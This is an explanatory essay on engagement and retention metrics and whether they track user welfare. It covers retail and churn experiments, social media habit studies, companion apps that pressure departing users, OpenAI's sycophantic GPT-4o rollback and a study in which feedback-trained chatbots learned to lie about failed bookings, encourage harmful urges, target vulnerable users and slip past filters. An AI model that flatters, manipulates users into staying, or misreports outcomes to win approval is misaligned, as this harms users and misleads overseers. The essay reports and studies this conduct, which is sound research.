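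- **No permanent effect:** Pauwels, Hanssens and Siddarth (2002), in *The Long-Term Effects of Price Promotions*, analyzed weekly sales of a perishable and a storable product and found almost no permanent change in whether people bought the product, which brand they chose or how much they took.
- **Positive:** Anderson and Simester cite Ailawadi and Neslin (1998), who found that people who bought more on promotion also used it up faster.

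Researchers disagree partly because they define "long run" differently. Some count any effect that lasts for quarters or years, while others count only permanent changes in sales. If sales dip for a year and then recover, the first group will report a negative long-run effect and the second will report none, even though a year of lower sales matters to the firm.

Without random assignment, researchers also have to rule out other reasons why sales changed. For example, a shop might discount a brand because a rival product has just launched, and the rival would then be partly responsible for the later fall in sales. A statistical model can account for the rival product only if the researchers think to include it and have the data.

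A supermarket experiment in Chile avoided much of this difficulty. In *Dynamic effects of price promotions*, Elberg, Gardete and colleagues (2018) varied the discounts on 170 products in ten stores. For five weeks, some stores offered discounts of about 30% and others offered 10%. For the next five weeks, all the stores offered 10% (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). Customers who had seen the deeper discounts were then 22.4% more likely than the others to buy promoted items. This later effect was 61% as large as the immediate effect of the deeper discounts.

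The same experiment in a smaller chain gave results in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant, perhaps because its stores were smaller. Five weeks is a short follow-up. Still, everyone saw the same prices in the second period, so the difference can't be a reaction to the current offer. Elberg and colleagues calculate that a small manufacturer can benefit when shoppers become more attentive to promotions, while firms with high margins may all be worse off as they compete for bargain hunters.

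A much larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found both good and bad effects. From March 12 to April 11, 2016, the company tested discounts on products that people had left in their shopping carts (Olin Business School, *Olin study*, 2019). The experiment involved more than 100 million customers, and the discounts doubled sales of the promoted products on the day of the promotion (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms*, 2020).

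In the following month, customers who had been eligible for the discounts looked at more products and bought more often. They also put a larger share of what they viewed into their carts, possibly hoping for another discount, and paid lower prices. These effects spread to sellers who had never offered a discount. A company that tracked only engagement would have counted the bargain hunting as a good result, because it showed up as more activity. Alibaba looked beyond engagement and chose not to expand the program aggressively, UCLA Anderson Review reports.

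### A call to keep customers that drove them away

Companies also make offers to reduce churn, and these can backfire even when they would save the customer money. For *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (2016), Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher worked with a South American mobile phone company whose customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month and could top it up at a worse rate. The researchers selected 64,147 customers who regularly spent far more than their plan covered and would have paid less on a larger plan.

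The company phoned 54,089 customers, chosen at random, and encouraged them to move to one of its two largest plans. Anyone who agreed within a month would get an extra $15 of credit a month for the next three months. The other 10,058 got no call. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers the company had called left, compared with 6.4% of those it had not.

Most of the harm was among the 53,261 people who declined the offer, of whom 10.1% left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. Only 828 people accepted, and 5.9% of them left. They were probably more loyal to begin with, because people who were already thinking of leaving had little reason to accept a new plan. A manager who compared only those who accepted with the control group would have wrongly concluded that the campaign worked.

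Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the call broke a habit. Many people stay with a phone company because they never think about changing, and a call about switching plans may prompt them to look at competitors as well. In support of this, people who declined the offer were more likely than the control group to change plans within the company (8.2% against 6.5%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for which customers tended to decline.

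The other explanation is that the call drew attention to how much people had been overspending. The call raised churn more among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month (from 6.7% to 11.5%) than among those with steadier spending (from 6.1% to 8.8%). It also raised churn more among people whose use was already falling.

To check whether customers left simply because they disliked hearing from their phone company, Ascarza and colleagues looked at another campaign by the same firm, which offered a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Churn was 0.54% among those who declined the offer and 0.41% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that campaign used text messages, which are easier to ignore than a phone call.

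Ascarza and colleagues acknowledge that they would need more than three months of data to estimate the effect on lifetime value. Churn of 6.4% and 10.0% over three months corresponds to monthly retention of about 97.8% and 96.5%. If the lower retention rate lasted, the formula above would put lifetime value more than a quarter lower, assuming equal margins and a monthly discount rate of 1%. If the call caused a single wave of departures and retention then returned to normal, the loss would be only about 4%, and smaller still if the people who left would soon have done so anyway.

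Other efforts to keep customers have succeeded. In a randomized trial at another telecommunications firm, described in *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, putting likely leavers on a list to be called reduced their churn by 1.9 percentage points from 17.2%. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* reports on a cloud computing provider that gave 366 of its 2,673 new customers early guidance on basic features. Among the customers who received it, the guidance halved the number who left in the first week and reduced the number of questions they asked by about 20%. One of these three campaigns raised churn by more than half, although a manager could have made a reasonable case for any of them in advance.

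### Running such a test on a chatbot

The effects of discounts may not carry over to chatbots, because users can't stock up on advice and most replies have no price that could later seem unfair. The research methods carry over much better, because chatbot developers also find it hard to tell whether users have changed or whether they are comparing different kinds of users.

Suppose a developer adds an optional warmer personality, and users who switch it on stay longer than those who don't. Like the 828 phone customers who accepted the new plan, they may already have been more attached to the product. To measure the option's effect, the developer has to offer it to randomly chosen users and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, including people who ignored the offer and people who left.

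How long a study needs to follow people depends on how slowly the effect develops. The catalog company needed two years because its customers bought about once a year. Many people use a chatbot every day, so a change in how often they ask it for advice might appear within weeks. A change in their friendships or their ability to work alone could take much longer, and a seven-day A/B test would be unlikely to detect it. Some companies that sell online advertising have run experiments long enough to see users' habits change.

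The Chilean experiment also suggests a way to test whether a chatbot has changed its users. A developer could give one group a flattering version for two months and another group a franker one, then give both groups the same version and keep measuring. If the flattering group then rated frank replies lower than the other group did, or asked friends for advice less often, the earlier version would have changed what they wanted. While the groups are using different versions, the developer can't distinguish such a change from a reaction to the version they have. A developer who stops measuring after withdrawing the weaker version therefore misses some of the most useful data.

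A developer needs separate results for new and established users, and should sort users by what they did before the test. Suppose a change raises six-month retention by 4 percentage points among new users and lowers it by 3 among established ones. When 60% of users are new, average retention rises by 1.2 points. When the product has matured and only 30% are new, it falls by 0.9 points. A developer who tested the change in the first year and kept it would then be relying on a result that no longer held. Developers therefore have to measure even the sign of the long-run effect for each group, and measure it again as the mix of users changes.

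## Does a user who keeps coming back benefit?

After the catalog and phone experiments, a developer might judge a chatbot by customer lifetime value instead of clicks or thumbs-ups. This would rule out some tactics that annoy users, like the pushy upgrade screen that raised monthly income but drove subscribers away. But lifetime value measures how much a user is worth to the company, and it tracks the user's own benefit only if people stay while the chatbot does them good and leave when it stops.

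### What a renewal can tell a developer

In August 2025, OpenAI told users, "Our goals are aligned with yours." It reasoned that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more from it and will subscribe long term. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

Retention carries information that a single rating lacks. Someone who bought a television on a chatbot's advice may have liked the reply, but by the time their subscription is due for renewal, they know whether the screen has the promised resolution. They also have to pay to renew, whereas rating a reply is free. Few users ever rate a reply, but every subscriber either renews or leaves, so retention figures include quiet users as well as delighted and annoyed ones.

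The model by Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports OpenAI's view, since people in it keep returning only if they expect to gain. But the gain can be small. The tempting chatbot worth 1 point per conversation would have kept its user just as the one worth 10 did.

### Thirty days on Chai

Chai Research was early to build a chatbot around engagement. Its app lets people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the behavior of the app's users. It predicted whether a user would keep talking after a reply, and whether they would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The team used the reward model only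 to choose among replies, not to train the chatbot.

They then gave new users a chatbot with one of three versions of the reward model, or with none, and recorded how many were active 30 days after their first conversation. The changes below are relative to the chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
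| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users had been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best version would have raised this to about 13%. The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, which supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent. Perhaps people return to a chatbot when its replies satisfy them, and a reply can prolong a conversation without being satisfying.

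Irvine and colleagues took engagement and entertainment to be what matters in a social chatbot. That is reasonable for a product meant to entertain, since readers also judge a novel partly by whether they want to finish it. But the experiment didn't measure mood, loneliness or any other aspect of user welfare, so it can't show whether the people who returned on day 30 were better off for doing so.

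### What lifetime value leaves out

The formula for lifetime value contains only margin, retention and a discount rate, so a user's welfare affects the result only by changing one of these. For example, two people might each pay $20 a month for a chatbot. One uses it every working day and costs the company $12 a month in computing. The other signed up for a single project, finished it and forgot to cancel, and costs almost nothing. If both are equally likely to renew next month, the second subscriber is worth about two and a half times as much to the company.

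People also stay with a chatbot because switching is a nuisance. Suppose a rival would be worth $3 a month more to a user, but switching would take $50 worth of effort because the current chatbot has stored details of the user's projects, family and health. The user would lose $14 by switching over one year, but gain $22 over two. A person who looks only a year ahead will stay with the worse chatbot. Replacing the stored history takes more effort as it grows, so retention can rise even if the replies never improve.

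Stored history may also improve the replies, which benefits the user. A developer could find out how much of users' loyalty comes from their stored history by letting them take it to a rival. People who stayed anyway would presumably be staying for the chatbot itself.

Dependence is hard to distinguish from benefit. The companion app Replika began charging for erotic messages while it was still running on OpenAI's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* that Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, recalls distraught users writing in forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Some of these users may have been right that their companions helped them, but the company could not tell from their payments whether they were.

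### How much use is habit?

Economists call a product addictive if using it now makes a person use it more later (habit formation) and people plan to cut down but then find they can't (a self-control problem). In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 to measure both in social media use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time.

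To test for habit, researchers offered randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their social media use over three weeks. These participants used it 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using it 12 minutes a day less.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let randomly chosen participants set daily time limits on their own apps, with the limits taking effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of these participants used them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People who trusted themselves to follow their own plans would have little reason to pay for the limits.

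Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. People who answer Facebook advertisements are not typical Americans, but the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to match the country. The researchers think the limits would have reduced use less if participants had set them without guidance.

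Judged by users' considered preferences, then, nearly a third of this use was a mistake. Users may still be better off with social media than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what people gain from an individual platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Habit alone can also be harmless, as when people use something more because they have become better at it.

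The results for felt well-being are less favorable. In an experiment Allcott published with other co-authors in 2020, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average). The participants paid to cut down on social media improved by the same amount, mostly because they concentrated better and were less distracted, but they were not significantly happier. These effects are modest, perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of what psychological interventions such as self-help therapy achieve. Still, they suggest that people can value a service highly and feel slightly better without it.

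The 31% figure may not hold for chatbots, because many people use them for work and don't need their friends to be there. Allcott and colleagues note that some people stay on social media mainly because they would miss out if they left alone. But a developer could easily run the same two tests on a chatbot, by paying some users to take a break and checking whether they use it less afterward, and by offering others a way to limit their own use. The trials in which people came to want AI companionship more while enjoying it less give some reason to expect a similar gap.

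ChatGPT shows reminders to take a break in long sessions, but the user can dismiss one immediately and keep chatting. In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants limits that they could lift only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. If temptation fades quickly, even a short wait may bring a person's choice closer to what they would have decided in advance.

### When the user says goodbye

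When a user says goodbye, some companion apps try to keep them chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps 200 times each, with a language model playing the user. In each test, the model sent a goodbye after four exchanges, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers examined the app's reply.

Five of the apps answered with emotional pressure in an average of 37.4% of cases. Most often, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In other cases, it implied that leaving would hurt it or described physically holding the user back. The sixth, a mental health app called Flourish, never did this, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

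Users don't always say goodbye, so the apps don't always get a chance to use these tactics. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, with the share passing half among some of the longest, so heavily engaged users probably encounter these tactics most.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either a neutral reply or one of five kinds of pressure, and people could stay up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it and to speak badly of it. The first two columns of figures below show behavior, and the last two show stated intentions on a scale from 0 to 100.

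| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to leave the app | Intention to speak badly of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Asks "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
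| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. They seem to have worked through curiosity or anger, since enjoyment did not explain the extra use. In a repeat test of the "one more thing" hint with 1,160 people, those who got the hint were much more curious than those who got a neutral reply, but they didn't expect continuing to be more enjoyable. The hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In a sample of people from the first experiment who kept writing after being pressured to stay, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite.

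The three harsher tactics significantly raised people's intentions to leave the app and to speak badly of it. If people acted on these intentions, a company that tracked churn would have a reason to stop using those tactics. But hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people in the conversation longest and did not measurably raise either intention, although people recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched only its retention figures would probably keep using that hint.

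Neither experiment measured retention over months. The extra use averaged less than a minute and a half in a single paid session, and the people who said they intended to leave had no account to close. The neutral reply in the second experiment was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the pressure look less damaging by comparison. The phone company's experiment, in contrast, counted customers who actually left.

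### Subscriptions, advertising and daily users

A company that sells flat-price subscriptions earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends another message, and it has to pay for the computing. It mainly needs subscribers to renew, and it still earns money from those who rarely use the chatbot. A company that sells advertising can earn something each time a user sees or clicks an ad, so it gains from extra messages as long as the ads bring in more than the replies cost. Advertising therefore gives a company a more direct incentive to increase use.

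The companion apps fit this pattern only loosely. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, and they pressured users in 59%, 57% and 13.5% of goodbyes, respectively. Replika and Character.ai had no advertisements but sold paid extras, and their rates were 31% and 26.5%. The apps with advertisements had a higher average rate, but this is weak evidence that advertising is the cause, because there were only five apps and one of those with advertisements, Chai, had the lowest rate of all.

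OpenAI now uses both subscriptions and advertising. In January 2026 it announced tests of ads on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. More expensive plans would stay ad-free. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and rules out ads near topics such as mental health. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay by the view or by the click, and if a user has personalization turned on, OpenAI can use their wider activity in the chatbot to choose ads.

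These ads still earn little per user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. The service has over a billion weekly users, so that is about a dollar per user per year, while a Go subscriber pays $96. OpenAI's finance chief later put the rate at $3 billion, but InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026) says she extrapolated this from one day, Cyber Monday. For now, OpenAI has far more to gain from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that user more ads.

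The balance could shift because OpenAI needs new income. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. A spokesman responded to the slowdown by pointing to the fast growth of the advertising business.

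Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began using a measure called "time-discounted revenue" as ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users. The name suggests something close to customer lifetime value, though based on revenue instead of profit. If so, the company has moved toward a longer horizon but still measures money.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps the system that selects ads separate from the one that writes replies. This makes it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer, but the company still has an interest in having people ask more questions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* raises the worry that a company might train a model to bring in advertising revenue, but doesn't claim that OpenAI trains ChatGPT this way.

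Pressure to increase use came before the ads. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

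A company can reach such a goal by attracting new people or by getting existing users to come more often. If the average user opened ChatGPT on three days a week, one more day about every seven weeks would be enough. Users might make that extra visit because the chatbot had become useful for something new, or only because it had become better at drawing them back. The goal also wouldn't conflict with the later promise about time spent, since a person can return every day and stay for two minutes.

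The memo also complicates OpenAI's argument that its goals align with its users', which relies on dissatisfied users being free to leave. Competition gives a company a reason to fix what users dislike, but some users may dislike a chatbot because it flatters them less. Here, the risk of losing users seems to have counted against a safer model.

Lawsuits could give companies a separate reason to care about users' welfare, because a company that expects to pay for harm will expect to earn less from heavy users. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their social media platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues describe the case as the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial.

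### Retention and welfare side by side

People who keep using a product may be better or worse off for it, and so may people who cut back. The best evidence on these four outcomes comes from research on social media and concerns users on average.

| | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps coming back** | Social media, by users' own valuation: a single platform gives Americans benefits worth at least $50 billion a year | Facebook, by felt well-being: users scored slightly lower than people who deactivated it for four weeks |
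| **Uses it less or leaves** | People paid to cut their social media use by 39%, whose felt well-being rose slightly | No good evidence: some catalog customers stayed away after price cuts, but nobody measured their welfare |

Facebook could go in either cell of the top row, depending on whether we measure welfare by what users would pay to keep Facebook or by how they feel. Chai's chatbot also belongs in the top row, but nobody can say which cell without a measure of its users' welfare.

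The bottom row matters for chatbots because a person may leave after getting what they came for. Someone who used a chatbot to prepare for a divorce and no longer needs it would count as churn, and so would someone who gave up on a demanding language tutor just before it began to help. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to survey people some months after they left, not only current users.

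## What happened when chatbots were trained on immediate approval?

In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw a new version of ChatGPT four days after starting its release, even though it had done better on both ratings and return visits. This is the best-known case of a company training a widely used chatbot partly on its users' immediate approval. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and employees later described the events to The New York Times. A few months before the release, researchers had produced worse behavior with simulated users, and others have since tried to work out how much training on approval is to blame.

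### OpenAI's account

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately and then combining the promising ones. The April update to GPT-4o, then the default model, combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. ChatGPT's memory of a person's earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment and did not name the ratings-based reward as the sole cause.

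A new reward can weaken an old one just by taking a share of the total. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.1 points below a frank one, the thumbs reward scores it 0.15 points above, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. Training that fully maximizes the formula given earlier (average score minus β times the KL divergence) multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(lead / β), where the lead is how far the flattering reply is ahead in the combined score. With β set to 0.05, the results are:

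| Weight on the thumbs reward | Lead of the flattering reply | Chance of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.100 | 12% |
| 25% | −0.038 | 32% |
| 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | +0.025 | 62% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights. In the example, the main reward penalizes flattery as much as before, but flattery still goes from uncommon to likely. Other changes could also increase flattery, so a developer who tests each change separately may see nothing alarming.

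OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluations and A/B test results over the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

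The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

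### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the update was known inside OpenAI as HH and was one of a handful of candidates that had reached A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own posts, OpenAI mentions only that it looks at "usage patterns" in such tests. If the employees are right, return visits, which OpenAI has presented as a healthier measure than time spent, also favored the flattering model.

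The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the hands-on testing.

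The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's posts are less definite. Neither account describes the obvious experiment of training the same model with and without the thumbs reward and comparing the two.

The thumbs reward doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's flattery, because OpenAI says it introduced that reward in the April update, and there were signs of flattery in March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG, the March version that the company had just restored. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The company kept GG because it didn't want to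 lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Users complained within hours or days of HH's release. One asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. But these complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the typical user may have liked HH as much as the people in the A/B test did. OpenAI has said it watched usage and feedback over that weekend, but it gave no figures, so it is unclear whether average approval fell or OpenAI decided that the model was bad for people who were still happy with it.

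The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Most users had HH for only a few days, so these cases are better evidence about ChatGPT in general during that period than about one update. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these crises would have happened anyway.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

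Williams and Carroll had studied the same kind of feedback in November 2024, under controlled conditions. They started with a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The team then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings:

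| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | To lie about it, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on trying something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To omit the risks, so that more users tried it |
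| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even the most extreme views |

The chatbot needed only a few rounds to learn these behaviors, which often went directly against its safety training. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times its size, did the same.

Most people in therapy don't want to hear that they should give in to a craving, so Williams and Carroll also ran a version in which only some users rewarded such advice. The researchers gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The chatbot learned to single out the vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total. The harm to those users showed little sign of decreasing as their share shrank.

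A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. If a chatbot has to treat everyone alike, honesty earns an average rating of 6.96 and encouragement earns 2.14. If it can tell the groups apart, it can raise the average to 7.04 by encouraging only the vulnerable users. Training strongly favors this strategy because it gains four points in every conversation with a vulnerable user, but a developer who looks at the overall average sees a gain of only 0.08.

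The chatbot could identify vulnerable users even when it wasn't told directly that they were gullible. Paid raters are harder to exploit because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. Users reveal a lot about themselves, and memory gives a chatbot even more information about them. Williams and Carroll warned that memory could let a chatbot learn harmful behavior that appears only with certain people. OpenAI later said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which is consistent with this warning.

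The team then tried to prevent the harm. They mixed in ordinary safety training, but this helped little even when it made up three-quarters of the data. They also had a second model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which worked better in some settings, though none of the several versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned instead to talk users out of traveling, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The second model often failed to detect this.

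Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and political settings. The second model caught most of the harmful conversations, but some borderline ones got through. From these, the chatbot learned what kind of reply was rated highly, and it then produced replies much worse than any it had trained on.

Standard tests also missed much of the change. Scores on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely moved, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. Extra safety training improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it launched HH, but these results suggest that a general sycophancy test can miss harm aimed at a few people. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning would not have been enough to identify the harm either, because the chatbot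 nearly always justified its harmful advice there as good for the user.

Williams and Carroll chose what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward the same things. They call the setup for risky advice unrealistic, and the models are far weaker than current ones. They argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people respond this way. They also cite a milder failure from a study by other researchers, in which models trained on the judgments of real human evaluators learned to persuade them that wrong answers were right.

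### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

Many researchers take sycophancy to be mainly a product of training on human preferences. Anderson and colleagues, for example, call it a predictable result of rewarding affirmation, and treat OpenAI's rollback as a sign that the problem is not rare. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this assumption on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. They gave every copy three tests:

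- **Pushback:** does the model abandon a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objects?
- **Opinion:** does it side with the view that the user has just expressed?
- **Personal advice:** does it validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise?

Averaging their results over the three models gives the following rates of sycophancy:

| Test | Base model | After imitating example replies | After preference training | Final model |
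|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The large jump in sycophancy on personal advice came when the models learned to imitate example replies, before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the others. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on all three tests during preference training. Its sycophancy score on the opinion test then rose another 12 points in the last stage of training, which used tasks with checkable answers rather than anyone's approval.

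Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should first examine the data they choose for the earlier stages of training. This is good evidence that preference training doesn't explain all flattery, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the thumbs reward in GPT-4o. The three models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies, whereas OpenAI added ratings from ChatGPT's own users. Other chatbots also write many of the example replies that developers use today. If those chatbots were trained on human approval, they could have passed on some of their flattery through these examples.

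Separate evidence suggests that preference data favor flattery. The study that introduced *ELEPHANT*, the benchmark Yang and colleagues used for personal advice, tested 11 models. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the models protected the user's self-image more than humans did, by 45 percentage points on average, and sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of moral conflicts. The ELEPHANT study also found that preference datasets reward this kind of behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theoretical account of how imperfect human feedback can lead a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

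These findings fit together if preference training multiplies the model's existing tendencies, as in the formula above. When flattering and frank replies score about the same, a model that has learned to flatter from examples will keep flattering. When flattery scores slightly higher, it can spread quickly, and when it scores lower, training can remove it. OpenAI's main reward seems to have scored flattery lower until the April changes weakened that reward. A developer who replaced quick ratings with later ones but kept the same examples might therefore keep much of the flattery, unless the new ratings clearly penalized it.

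### Ratings in real conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They could not follow the users afterward, so they measured "disempowerment potential", the risk of the three harms described earlier: false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments and actions against the user's own values. A language model rated each risk in each transcript as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a delusion, for instance, counted as severe.

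Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

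When Claude risked leaving someone with a false belief, it was most often by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing the falsehood itself. In some conversations, users described ordinary technical glitches or coincidences as proof that someone was spying on them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it, so their claims tended to grow as the conversation went on.

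The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where two ratings chosen at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. The transcripts also rarely show what happened to users. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

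To find out whether users liked these conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of risk and across subjects. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker one. People who confide in a chatbot may also rate more generously.

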